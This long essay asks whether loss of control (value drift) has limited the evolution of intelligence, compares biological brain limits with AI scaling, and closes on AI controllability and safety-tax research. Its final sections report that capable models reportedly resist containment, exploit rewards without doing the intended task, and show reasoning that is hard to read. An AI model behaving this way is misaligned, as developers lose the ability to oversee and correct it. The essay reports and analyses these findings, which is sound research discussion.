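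Arold therefore suggests that intelligence usually causes harm of its own. Capuchin monkeys are clever and learn from each other, but they spend a lot of time on unproductive or dangerous social behaviour, including a game of poking eyeballs. Their main cause of death is fighting with other capuchins. He also points to mental illness in humans, which he thinks may come with the complex brain circuits that language and social life require. Intelligent animals can also use up their food. On some islands in Thailand, macaques became so good at opening shellfish with stones that they severely depleted the supply.

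Arold speculates that human ancestors escaped these harms because their brains grew quickly and they lived far apart, at about 10 people per 100 square kilometres. His argument depends heavily on the claim that human intelligence should have evolved more often if it did no harm. He accepts that nobody can calculate how likely a species is to combine all the necessary features. If a species needed five independent features, each found in one species in 50, only one species in about 312 million would have all five. Human intelligence could therefore be very rare even if each feature were fairly common and intelligence did no harm.

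James Miles, who writes about evolution, argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024) that cheating limits the evolution of intelligence, because cleverer primates are better at cheating, which makes large groups unstable. His examples are baboons, which live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees and bonobos, which rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. But Dunbar found that primates with a relatively larger neocortex generally live in larger groups, so these examples don't represent primates as a whole.

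*Intelligence as a bad* (PhilGoetz, 2012) compares intelligence to pollution, because it may benefit an individual while harming everyone else. The comparison draws on a computer model from *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012), in which small neural networks repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. According to PhilGoetz, McNally and colleagues reported that more intelligent networks cooperated less in one game and more in another, but they used a statistical test that ignores the size of each change. PhilGoetz reads their graph as showing that average cooperation fell in both games.

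One commenter replied that these games leave out inventions, which are a large part of how intelligence benefits other people. Another quoted economic research in which test scores have only a modest effect on a person's own wages but correlate strongly with how well countries do. If that correlation is causal, human intelligence benefits other people on balance.

| Proposal | How intelligence does harm | Do genes lose control? |
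|---|---|---|
| bhauth | People come to value things other than reproduction | Yes |
| Miller | People satisfy their drives without reproducing | Yes |
| Arold: social life | Animals waste time and kill each other | Sometimes |
| Arold: mental illness | Complex brains break down more often | No |
| Arold: food supply | Animals use up what they eat | No |
| Miles | Cheating makes groups unstable | No |
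| PhilGoetz | Individuals gain at the group's expense | No |

A successful cheat leaves more offspring than its neighbours, so its intelligence helps spread its genes. Evidence that clever animals cheat or fight over mates therefore wouldn't support the control hypothesis. Capuchin fights and games would support it only if the participants had fewer offspring as a result, and Arold doesn't report this.

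### Can harm to the group stop intelligence from evolving?

The proposals about groups face an old objection, which is that natural selection on groups is usually weak. Suppose clever animals have 10 percent more offspring than their neighbours, but everyone has fewer offspring as the clever share of the population, p, rises. If 1 means that an animal exactly replaces itself, then:

clever animals = 1.1 × (1 − 0.2p)

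other animals = 1 × (1 − 0.2p)

The harm falls equally on everyone, so clever animals always leave 10 percent more offspring than the others and eventually make up the whole population, even though their intelligence harms the group. Each then leaves only 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 offspring, and the population shrinks by 12 percent per generation.

Competition between groups could change this outcome if cleverer groups died out, and less clever ones replaced them, faster than cleverness spread within each group. This is difficult because groups usually last longer than individuals, and animals that move between groups carry their genes with them. When a commenter raised the objection, PhilGoetz answered that group selection does occur and that the mathematical arguments against it are flawed. But group selection would also have to outweigh the individual's advantage in each generation. In McNally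 and colleagues' games, an arms race between strategies selected for more intelligence.

The same objection applies to macaques that use up their shellfish, but not to value drift. An animal that loses interest in reproduction has fewer offspring itself, so selection can act directly on that loss.

### Why brain size can't settle the question

Selection against value drift could keep brains small, but so could a shortage of energy. Suppose an animal has cognitive capacity c, in arbitrary units. Its capacity brings a benefit of 12√c, costs c in energy and costs kc through loss of control:

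fitness = 12√c − c − kc

At the best capacity, one more unit adds as much as it costs:

6/√c = 1 + k

c = (6 / (1 + k))²

The best capacity is 36 when there is no loss of control (k = 0) and 16 when k = 0.5. But an energy cost of 1.5c with no loss of control also gives a best capacity of 16.

| Species | Energy cost | Control cost | Best capacity | Fitness at that capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
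| A | c | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| B | c | 0.5c | 16 | 24 |
| C | 1.5c | 0 | 16 | 24 |

Species B and C have the same capacity and the same fitness, so a biologist couldn't tell which one had a problem with control just by measuring their brains and counting their young. A species with a smaller benefit, 8√c, and an energy cost of c would also evolve a capacity of 16.

Changing the food supply would distinguish species B from species C. If food became so plentiful that the energy cost halved, the best capacity would rise to 36 in species B but to 64 in species C. Such an experiment would take many generations, but researchers could compare individuals instead. Intelligence benefits an animal largely by helping it get food and stay healthy. Comparing animals with equal food, health and development removes most of that benefit along with the energy cost, leaving the effect of intelligence on how each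 animal uses what it has.

The control hypothesis then makes several predictions that a shortage of energy doesn't:

- With food, health and development held equal, more intelligent individuals leave fewer descendants.
- They do so because they put more time or resources into things that don't help them reproduce, and not because they are ill or infertile.
- When life becomes safe and food plentiful, intelligence rises and the number of children falls. bhauth suggests this might happen if people have some mechanism that lengthens childhood in good conditions.
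- Selection stops favouring genes for greater intelligence even where energy is no longer scarce.

Nobody has properly tested the first two predictions in animals. The breeding experiments and the studies of tame animals couldn't separate a loss of control from other causes. However, wild animals that do well on cognitive tests fare better than others more often than they fare worse. Far more data exist for humans.

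### Do more intelligent people have fewer children?

In *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023) studied 953,692 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981, most of whom had taken a cognitive test for military service. Men with higher scores became fathers later but ended up with more children. If every child had inherited their father's score, the average would have risen by about 0.5 IQ points in a generation.

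The pattern came mainly from men in the lowest-scoring group, who were the most likely to have no children. Among fathers, higher scorers were more likely to have a second child, but lower scorers were more likely to have larger families.

In *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, Kolk and Barclay (2019) compared brothers, which controls for much of their upbringing. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.56 fewer children than brothers with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest-scoring group had 0.09 more. Among men with the same level of education, higher scorers also had more children.

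These results are the opposite of what the control hypothesis predicts, but they aren't a full test. Neither comparison adjusted for income or health, and men who score well may find it easier to support a family or attract a partner. Value drift could still have caused a loss smaller than these advantages. The studies also leave out women, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg cite other research in which women with higher scores have fewer children.

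Using British genetic data on both sexes, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that people with genetic variants linked to education and earnings have fewer children. They explain this with an economic model in which a person values both income and children, and each child takes time away from work. If a child takes up 10 percent of a parent's working time, that costs £2,000 a year for a parent who earns £20,000 and £6,000 for one who earns £60,000. Higher earners can also afford more children, so a higher wage can either raise or lower the number they have.

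In this model, people with different wages can have different numbers of children even if they want children equally. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui also considered whether the variants might weaken the desire for children, which is close to what bhauth proposes. This effect should be stronger among people with more education and higher earnings, but the association was weaker in those groups. This is some of the most direct evidence against value drift, although it depends on the model being right, and the variants are only loosely related to intelligence.

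Choosing income over children can still be a loss of control, because extra income helps spread a person's genes only if it leads to more descendants. Having fewer children might lead to more descendants if those children went on to have larger families, but Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that people from smaller families had slightly fewer children themselves. The British results therefore fit Miller's version better than bhauth's, since people may be following ordinary desires in conditions where those desires no longer lead to as many children.

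### Birth control and human success

Contraception seems to be an obvious case of intelligence keeping genes from being passed on. People evolved to enjoy sex because it led to children, and then they invented ways to have sex without children. In Norway, men's average number of children by age 40 fell from 1.9 to 1.5 across the generations that Bratsberg and Rogeberg studied.

That fall was of similar size in every score group, so it probably didn't happen because more intelligent people lost interest in having children. Schooling, work and access to contraception changed for everyone. The fall fits bhauth's prediction that safe, well-fed people will have fewer children, but almost any explanation based on modern life would also predict it. Nearly all humans may be intelligent enough to limit their families once they have the means.

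In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues that contraception is a minor detail. He points out that humans are more than 10,000 times as numerous as a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually made animals stop reproducing, he would expect archaeologists to find the ruins of clever species that had died out. He thinks evolution gave humans many overlapping drives that favour reproduction, so it matters little if some fail in some people.

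Several commenters objected that natural selection doesn't maximise the size of a population. It favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, even if the species shrinks, as in the example of the clever animals that harmed their group. By that standard, people who could raise six children but choose to have one are not doing what selection favours. Cannell replied that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans are successful by any reasonable measure.

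Cannell is right that intelligence hasn't been a disaster for human genes so far, but we can't infer from this that still more intelligence would help. Species B in the worked example has a fitness of 24 with its brain and 0 without it, yet loss of control keeps its capacity at 16 instead of 36. The lack of ruins is weak evidence against a limit from loss of control. If selection stops intelligence from increasing before the harm outweighs the gain, no species would become clever enough to build a city and then die out. The lack of ruins is stronger evidence against Miller's idea that technological species usually amuse themselves to extinction.

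Selection may also correct low fertility. Suppose 10 percent of people inherit a strong desire for children and have three each, while everyone else has 1.5. If children always share their parents' tendency, the first group doubles relative to the rest in each generation and makes up 64 percent of the population after four. Miller expects a similar change, in which people who resist entertainment and contraception come to predominate. Real change would be much slower, because children often don't share their parents' wishes and culture can change family size faster than genes can.

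Women generally can't tell exactly when they are fertile, and the timing of ovulation varies a lot. *Self-Deception about Fecundity in Women* (2020) models the Burley hypothesis, according to which selection favoured these traits because women who knew their fertile days could avoid pregnancy. If so, humans have already evolved traits that make it harder to use their intelligence to avoid having children. The model derives consequences of the hypothesis but doesn't test it. Some other primates also conceal their fertile periods, so deliberate family planning can't be the only reason this evolves.

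### Was human intelligence already at its limit?

If value drift had stopped human intelligence from increasing, genetic variants that raise intelligence should have stopped spreading by recent prehistory. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, tested for changes in the frequency of genetic variants using DNA from 15,836 ancient people. Over 10,000 years, the average genetic score for performance on intelligence tests rose by about 0.74 standard deviations. Most of the selection happened more than 2,000 years ago. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports a similar rise in a score for general cognition, although a part of the score linked to language stayed the same.

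This is evidence against the idea that humans had reached a fixed limit before farming began. It also conflicts with Miles's claim that natural selection stopped acting on human intelligence once culture and language held large groups together. But farming could have raised the best level of intelligence by making intelligence more useful, and selection could then have stopped at a new limit. Akbari and colleagues also warn that the variants linked to test scores overlap heavily with those that protect against type 2 diabetes, so selection may have been acting on how the body uses food rather than on intelligence.

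The same study is relevant to Arold's suggestion that mental illness is a side effect of intelligence. Variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia became less common over the same period, lowering the average genetic risk score by about 0.74 standard deviations. In *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026) studied 76,783 people without schizophrenia and found that those with rare damaging variants in genes linked to the illness scored lower on general cognition.

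If higher intelligence came with a higher risk of schizophrenia, we would expect the opposite in both cases. Arold could still be right that human brains break down more often than simpler ones, because we can't infer from differences between people whether the whole species faces a risk that other species avoid.

### Mutation load

Intelligence might also stop increasing because every generation has new mutations, some of which damage the genes behind it. Selection takes time to remove the harmful mutations, and the damage that remains in a population is its mutation load. If a highly intelligent brain needs thousands of genes to work well together, very few people may inherit a nearly undamaged set, and selection may be unable to raise average intelligence any further.

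bhauth considered this explanation and rejected it because human minds vary so much. Some people can't picture objects or remember faces, and others experience sounds as colours or have some other form of synaesthesia. Very intelligent people vary in these ways too. If high intelligence needed one precise genetic design, bhauth would expect them to be more alike.

This isn't a strong reason, because minds with different strengths could all suffer from harmful mutations, just as cars with very different designs can all run badly if enough of their parts are worn. bhauth mentions that intelligence might need precision at some level beneath this variety, but dismisses the possibility without giving evidence.

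Genetic studies show that some mutation load exists. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* found that, among 321,843 people, those with more rare damaging variants had less education, slower reactions and lower scores on a reasoning test. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that rare variants in protein-coding genes explain only about 1 percent of the differences between adults.

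That small percentage doesn't mean that the load is small. Suppose people carry an average of 100 harmful mutations, scattered at random, and each lowers IQ by 0.1 points. The average person then loses 10 points. But most people carry between 80 and 120 mutations, so the differences between them are small:

standard deviation in number of mutations = √100 = 10

standard deviation in IQ from mutations = 10 × 0.1 = 1 point

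share of all variation in IQ = 1² / 15² = 0.4%

Mutations could therefore hold back everyone's intelligence while explaining almost none of the differences between people.

Malawsky and colleagues give a better test of the idea that very high intelligence needs unusual genetic precision. They studied rare variants that disable genes in 6,495 British children. At age four, these variants had 3.9 times as large an effect near the bottom of the IQ range as near the top. By age 16, the effects were about equal. If very high intelligence needed unusual precision, the effect should have been largest near the top, but it wasn't at either age.

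The biologist Gerald Crabtree goes further, arguing that human intelligence has been declining for thousands of years because settled societies protect people from their mistakes. Collins (2012), in *The decline in intelligence?*, replies that medieval farmers had little protection and that rich people had about twice as many children as poor ones, so selection probably continued. The ancient DNA results also make a general decline less likely, although they track common variants better than rare mutations.

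Mutation load and loss of control predict different things about who has fewer children. Under mutation load, the same mutations should lower both intelligence and reproduction. *Rare genetic variants in genes and loci* found that British adults with rare variants linked to developmental disorders scored lower on cognitive tests and had fewer children, though the difference in children was statistically significant only in men. The high rate of childlessness among the lowest-scoring Norwegian men fits this prediction, but illness, poverty or trouble finding a partner could also explain it. Loss of control predicts that people whose brains work unusually well will have fewer children than others with the same resources, but no study has yet made that comparison.

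## Energy, training and scale: biological limits compared with AI

The best-supported limits on brain size come from having a body. An animal has to find enough food to run its brain, live long enough to use it, and raise young that must learn everything again. Artificial intelligence (AI) also uses energy and takes time to train, but the companies that build it can meet these needs in ways no animal can.

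The most capable AI systems in 2026 are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. A developer trains a network by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting the strength of its connections. The result is a model, which people use by sending it requests. The table does not include any cost of keeping a more capable model under control.

| Limit in animals | Counterpart in AI | Reason |
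|---|---|---|
| Energy to run the brain | Weaker | A developer can buy more power if the output pays for it |
| Growth before the brain is useful | Weaker | Training is expensive, but a half-trained model has no predators |
| Birth | None | A model has no mother |
| Wiring and delay | Weaker | Signals travel faster, but chips still have to wait for data |
| Slow reproduction | None | Developers can copy a trained model |
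| Paying again in every generation | Weaker | Copies need no training, but a new model usually does |

### Running energy

A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 480 watt-hours (Wh) a day. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (2026), a Microsoft Research study, estimates that a query to one of the most capable models typically uses 0.31 Wh in an efficient data centre. The brain uses that much in about a minute. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google gives a similar figure of 0.24 Wh for a text prompt to its Gemini model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives 0.34 Wh for a ChatGPT query.

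AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more energy than chatbots because they read and write much more text. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather gave a coding agent 1,138 prompts over eight weeks in 2026. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, he estimates that these prompts used between 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours (kWh). At the rate for chatbot prompts, they would have used about 0.3 kWh. His brain would have used 27 kWh over the same eight weeks.

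The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts (GW), and will use about 950 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 (Eco-Business, *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*). These totals include computing other than AI. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts AI computing alone at tens of gigawatts.

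| Use | Energy or power | Equivalent for a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|
| Typical chatbot query | 0.31 Wh | 56 seconds |
| Hausfather's average agent prompt | 62 to 290 Wh | 3 to 14.5 hours |
| Data centre that the company xAI brought online in 122 days | 140 megawatts | 7 million brains |
| Possible training run by 2030 | 10 GW | 500 million brains |
| All data centres in 2025 | 55 GW | 2.8 billion brains |

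These figures don't settle whether brains or computers are more efficient. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling et al., 2021) puts the brain at millions of times more energy-efficient than a supercomputer of similar computing power, but that comparison doesn't measure the energy each uses to finish the same work. If a person needed half an hour to write a chatbot's answer to one prompt, their brain would use 10 Wh. Ostrovsky's figure for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot is 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

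### Money, chips and power supply

An animal can use only the energy it gets from food or has stored as fat. If its brain needed 2,000 watts, 100 times as much as a human's, it would have to eat about 41,000 kcal a day for the brain alone. A company running a 2,000-watt machine for a year would use 17,520 kWh, which costs about $3,500 at 20 cents per kWh. If the machine did the work of a software engineer who earns $200,000 a year, the electricity would be a minor expense.

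The income from an AI model can then pay for a larger one. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), an interview with the AI researcher, the host gives the example of a model that costs $100 million to train and earns $500 million, leaving $400 million for the next one. Companies can also spend before they earn. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that five large technology companies made more than $400 billion in capital investments that year, and that the total was set to rise by another 75 percent in 2026.

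Electricity costs little compared with chips, so Ostrovsky expects that operators who can afford the chips can usually pay for the power. Getting the power delivered is harder. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. If that continues, a single training run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 GW.

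Better efficiency hasn't reduced AI's total energy use so far, because people have given AI more tasks and harder ones. According to Enlit, the IEA found that the energy used per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025.

Shulman describes how AI growth could eventually slow. Companies can keep moving a larger share of the world's money, chips and researchers into AI until they have moved most of what is available. After that, spending can grow only about as fast as the economy. This limit on AI has little to do with the energy limit on any one brain.

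### Training compared with childhood

At 20 watts, a human brain uses about 3,500 kWh in its first 20 years, enough to power an average American household for four months. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about as much energy as a small town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Developing a model also takes computing beyond the final run. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development.

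So a model's "childhood" uses far more energy than a human's, but making it longer is less risky. Shulman gives the example of a small animal with a 50 percent chance of dying every few months. If the period is three months, the chance of surviving a 30-month childhood is:

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

Nearly every animal that had such a long childhood would die before benefiting from it. Training an AI model for ten times as long costs only about ten times as much, and if a chip fails, the developer can restart from a saved copy. Delay still matters, because the developer has to pay for its chips while it waits, and a rival may release a better model first.

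Shulman goes further and argues that animals are badly undertrained. In its work on a model called Chinchilla, DeepMind estimated how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training data. Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that applying this rule to a network the size of a human brain would suggest millions of years of education. This extrapolates far beyond the language models the rule was fitted to, and he says himself that brains learn more efficiently than models do. His point about death rates doesn't depend on this estimate.

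### Copying what a model has learned

Developers can spread the cost of training over every use of a model and all its copies:

energy per query = training energy / number of queries + energy to answer

The energy used in training is spread over all the queries a model answers, so a company can justify a training run that would make no sense for a single user. If training takes 100 gigawatt-hours, it adds 100 kWh to each query when people send a million, but only 0.1 Wh when they send a trillion.

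An animal can't spread the time and energy of its childhood across many copies of itself. Korteling and colleagues point out that a skill learned by a biological system stays in that system, while a digital system's skills can be transferred directly to others of the same kind. Humans pass on knowledge by teaching, but each student still takes years to learn.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov won against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. If the team's members had been AI systems, they could have copied the best player's skill to everyone else. Yudkowsky later noted that Kasparov was also reading the team's online discussions, which makes his win weaker evidence that people combine their abilities badly.

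Each copy of a model still needs hardware to run, so twice as many copies working at once need about twice as many chips. A new model may also have to be trained from scratch, which is the closest AI comes to the biological need to train a new brain in every generation. But the developers keep their data, their code and what they learned from earlier models.

### Wiring and delay

Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres per second, so even the fastest take about 1.25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels about 250 km through optical fibre in that time, so two data centres in different cities can exchange a signal about as quickly as two sides of a brain.

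But a delay wastes more computation in a chip than in a neuron, because the chip works much faster. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that developers use for training each perform trillions of calculations per second, so each could do more than a billion calculations during a wait of 1.25 milliseconds. Processors also lose time when they can't exchange enough data at once. Ostrovsky thinks developers will get round the limited output of single power plants by linking several data centres with fibre, which would make communication between chips more important.

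Packing chips close together shortens the wiring but makes them harder to cool. Less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, and much of the rest removes heat. Large AI systems have faster wires than brains and no skull to limit their size, but they are still subject to similar trade-offs between size, distance and energy.

### Shulman's comparison between brains and models

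Shulman argues that a larger brain is like a larger model, and that a longer childhood is like longer training. Compared with chimpanzees, humans have brains about three times as large and more years to learn. AI models have likewise gained new abilities as developers made them larger and trained them more.

On this account, human ancestors reached a point where a larger brain and a longer childhood had smaller drawbacks relative to their benefits. Hunting and fire helped supply the energy for a larger brain. A longer life made years of learning less risky, and a child with language and skilled adults nearby could learn more in each of those years. Larger connected groups also kept more of their inventions. Shulman mentions that the small, isolated population of Tasmania lost some of its fishing techniques.

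The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, concluded that the pressures that kept other animals' brains small don't act on neural networks, so these networks should keep getting smarter with scale. He is mostly right about the pressures, but their absence doesn't guarantee that larger networks will be smarter. That claim needs evidence from AI itself. How a network uses its extra units matters as well as how many it has. An elephant, for example, has about three times as many neurons as a human, but 98 percent of them are in its cerebellum, perhaps to control its trunk.

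In an online discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman says that brain volume explains only a minority of the genetic differences in human cognitive ability. He leans towards the comparison with AI models but calls it "not cleanly and conclusively shown".

He also uses brain size to explain why human brains didn't keep growing. Assume a correlation of 0.25 between brain size and cognitive ability, and count a doubling of brain size as about eight standard deviations:

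8 × 0.25 = 2 standard deviations of ability

The gain would be about 30 IQ points, but the brain's energy use would rise from 20 to 40 percent of what the whole body now uses at rest. In a famine, the extra energy needed could easily matter more than the extra ability. The 30 points are only a rough guess, because the calculation extends a correlation among living people far beyond the range of their brain sizes. Still, it shows how an improvement that requires too much energy for a hunter-gatherer could be well worth the money for a company.

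### Pope's objection

Shulman compares training an AI model with learning during one lifetime. Others compare it with evolution, but Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this is a mistake. As in Lee's account of genes and brains, natural selection changes how a learner is built, and most of what each learner finds out is lost when it dies. Evolution is more like designing a series of learning systems and deleting each one after use than like training a model.

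The difference matters for the "sharp left turn", a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities. Some people expect it partly because human abilities grew quickly after a long period of slow evolution. Pope attributes that growth to humans finding a way to keep what they learned. If a brain makes two updates per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to make one. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives through culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

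AI developers have no comparable store of unused learning, because they already put large amounts of computing into single models that they keep. Pope doubted that OpenAI used as much computing to tune GPT-4's design as it did on the final training run. Ostrovsky's figures suggest that developers now use several times as much on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run. Even recovering all of that would multiply the computing behind a model by perhaps five or ten, far less than a billion.

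This is a strong objection to predicting a jump in AI abilities from the speed of human history. A jump could still happen for other reasons, and Pope names two: AI systems could speed up AI research or find their own training data. The objection also does little to weaken Shulman's comparison, because Pope agrees that our ancestors' individual abilities rose smoothly as their brains became larger or more efficient.

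### Does evolution show that AI is easy?

Our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Even if it evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone able to ask how easily it evolves would live on such a planet. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, raise this as a problem for the older argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well.

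Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved complex behaviour separately, so evolving it from a simple nervous system probably didn't take extraordinary luck, although these animals' brains may work in ways that can't scale up to human ability. If evolution had to pass several extremely unlikely steps before the Earth became uninhabitable, those steps should be spread out over Earth's history. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one is likely to have happened in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

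Simulating a billion years of nervous systems in a single year would take an estimated 10^31 to 10^44 calculations per second. Even the low figure comes to about 3 × 10^38 calculations over the year, roughly 3 trillion times the 10^26 or so used in recent training runs for the most capable models. Developers don't need to repeat evolution to build useful AI. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and it often favoured animals that matured quickly over clever ones.

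Yudkowsky adds that what is hard for evolution may be easy for an engineer. Freely rotating wheels are very rare in living things because a half-evolved wheel is usually useless. Selection is also slow. In a population of 500,000, a new gene that raises fitness by 3 percent has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone, and if it does, it takes around 875 generations. He therefore expects each stage to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, but by different amounts, so the time evolution took is a poor guide to how long engineers will need.

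### Which biological findings help forecast AI

The human brain runs on 20 watts, which shows that a physical system can do a great deal with very little power, but this doesn't limit systems that can use more. We can't infer anything about how capable AI can become from the width of the human pelvis or from the brain size at which apes would breed too slowly to survive.

The rule that growth stops when the next increase would lose more than it gains also applies to AI, with losses and gains measured in money rather than offspring. So does the finding that communication takes up a greater share of a network's resources as the network grows. Human evolution also suggests that a large network is much more valuable when it has plenty to learn from, so forecasters have reason to watch the supply of training data as well as chips. To estimate when AI growth will stop, or at what size, forecasters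 need measurements of AI itself, such as how much a model improves when its developer doubles the computing power, and whether customers will pay for the improvement.

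## Does controllability limit the development of capable AI?

A developer with enough money, chips and electricity to build a more capable model might still hold back because it couldn't control what the model did. Losing control here means that the model does things the developer doesn't want, whereas in evolution it means that an animal's behaviour stops serving reproduction.

Applied to AI, the control hypothesis combines three claims:

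- More capable models are harder to control.
- Making a model controllable reduces its capability.
- Developers therefore build or release less capable models than they otherwise would.

Any of these could be true without the others. A company might find a model very hard to control and release it anyway. Safety training might make every model slightly worse at mathematics, including weak models that nobody had trouble controlling. A developer might hold a model back because it is too expensive to run. So a drop in a model's test scores after safety training doesn't show that anyone delayed its release, and staff being afraid of a model doesn't show that controlling it would make it less capable.

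### Could value drift hold AI near human level?

bhauth's essay *human intelligence may be alignment limited* uses value drift in humans as evidence about machines. If drift limits human intelligence, then evolution has produced a system that trades capability against alignment, which here means behaviour that serves the goals the system was selected for. bhauth thinks AI systems would probably face a similar trade-off.

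The argument extends to AI that improves itself. Each improvement requires different actions from the last, so the system has to keep pursuing a more intelligent successor while its methods change completely. bhauth suggests that this goal may survive because greater intelligence is useful for almost any other goal, or that the original design may determine how far self-improvement can go, in which case drift "may limit AI to approximately human-level intelligence". A commenter doubted that drift would be the same in a mind built very differently from a human one. bhauth expected AI to be much like a human mind on different hardware, but the commenter replied that AI has different constraints and develops through a different kind of search.

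Results from 2026 are evidence against a limit on AI capability near human level, at least in mathematics. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It found a space with the topology (roughly, the overall shape) of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which is the structure needed to do calculus on a space. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted the central theorem. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) calls the conjecture the last great problem of geometric topology. One of the model's two proofs builds on Morrison's earlier research.

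According to Mills's Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude also helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

These results don't rule out every effect of drift. Developers trained the models, while bhauth's limit applies to systems that improve themselves. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Even if a model pursued something its developer didn't want, Lean could still check its proof. Nobody has a similar check for a model that spends a year running a company. Drift could therefore limit how much unsupervised work people can safely give a model, even if it doesn't limit how intelligent the model becomes.

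### Are more capable models harder to control?

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model of 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) with three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Other teams had developed all three from the original model. All three scored higher than the original on a test of advanced science questions, but they also gave harmful answers more often. The most accurate of the three gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of harmful questions, compared with 16.7 percent for the original.

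Training the reasoning models to solve problems may have weakened their earlier training to refuse harmful requests, so greater ability may not be the cause. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern when they tested three sizes of one family of reasoning models before adding their own safety training. The models handled 33, 52 and 77 percent of direct harmful requests safely, and the largest and most capable did best. On this measure, more capable models aren't always harder to control.

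Refusing harmful requests is only a small part of control, and the models in these experiments are much weaker than the best ones in 2026. More than two dozen sources told Mills that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Developers train these models partly by rewarding success at tasks, and more capable models are better at finding ways to earn the reward without doing what the developer intended. Researchers also find it harder to tell from a model's written reasoning what the model is doing.

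This is the most relevant evidence that control gets harder as capability rises, because it concerns the most capable models. But the sources are anonymous, and the report gives no measurements that outsiders could use to compare generations of models.

### What safety training costs

Researchers call a loss of ability caused by safety training a safety tax, or alignment tax. Sun and colleagues define it as:

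safety tax = performance before − performance after

If performance stays the same or improves, the tax is zero.

Huang and colleagues measured a large one. They trained the most accurate of their three reasoning models five times over on a set of 1,000 safety examples. In one version of the set, each example had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In the other, the examples came from the SafeChain dataset and had long reasoning before the refusal. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests.

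| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain reduced harmful answers by about half and accuracy by only 7 points.

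The other two reasoning models make this apparent trade of ability for safety less clear. After SafeChain training, one lost only 1 point on the science test, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. The other became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5 to 30.5 percent, so greater safety can't explain its 8-point loss on the test.

A better explanation is that models lose ability when they train on text unlike their own. Huang and colleagues suggested this because the model that lost only 1 point came from the same family as the one that wrote the SafeChain examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the idea by rewriting safety examples to resemble the output of the model being trained. Compared with ordinary training, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent on the short-refusal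 dataset and 21.2 percent on another, without making the models less safe. Models also lost more ability when the examples were less like their own text.

### Training that costs little

Sun and colleagues tried to remove the tax by training on safety and reasoning together. At each step, they calculated the change to the model that would most improve safety, s, and the change that would most improve reasoning, r. If the two conflicted, they removed the part of s that worked against r:

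s′ = s − ((s · r) / (r · r)) × r

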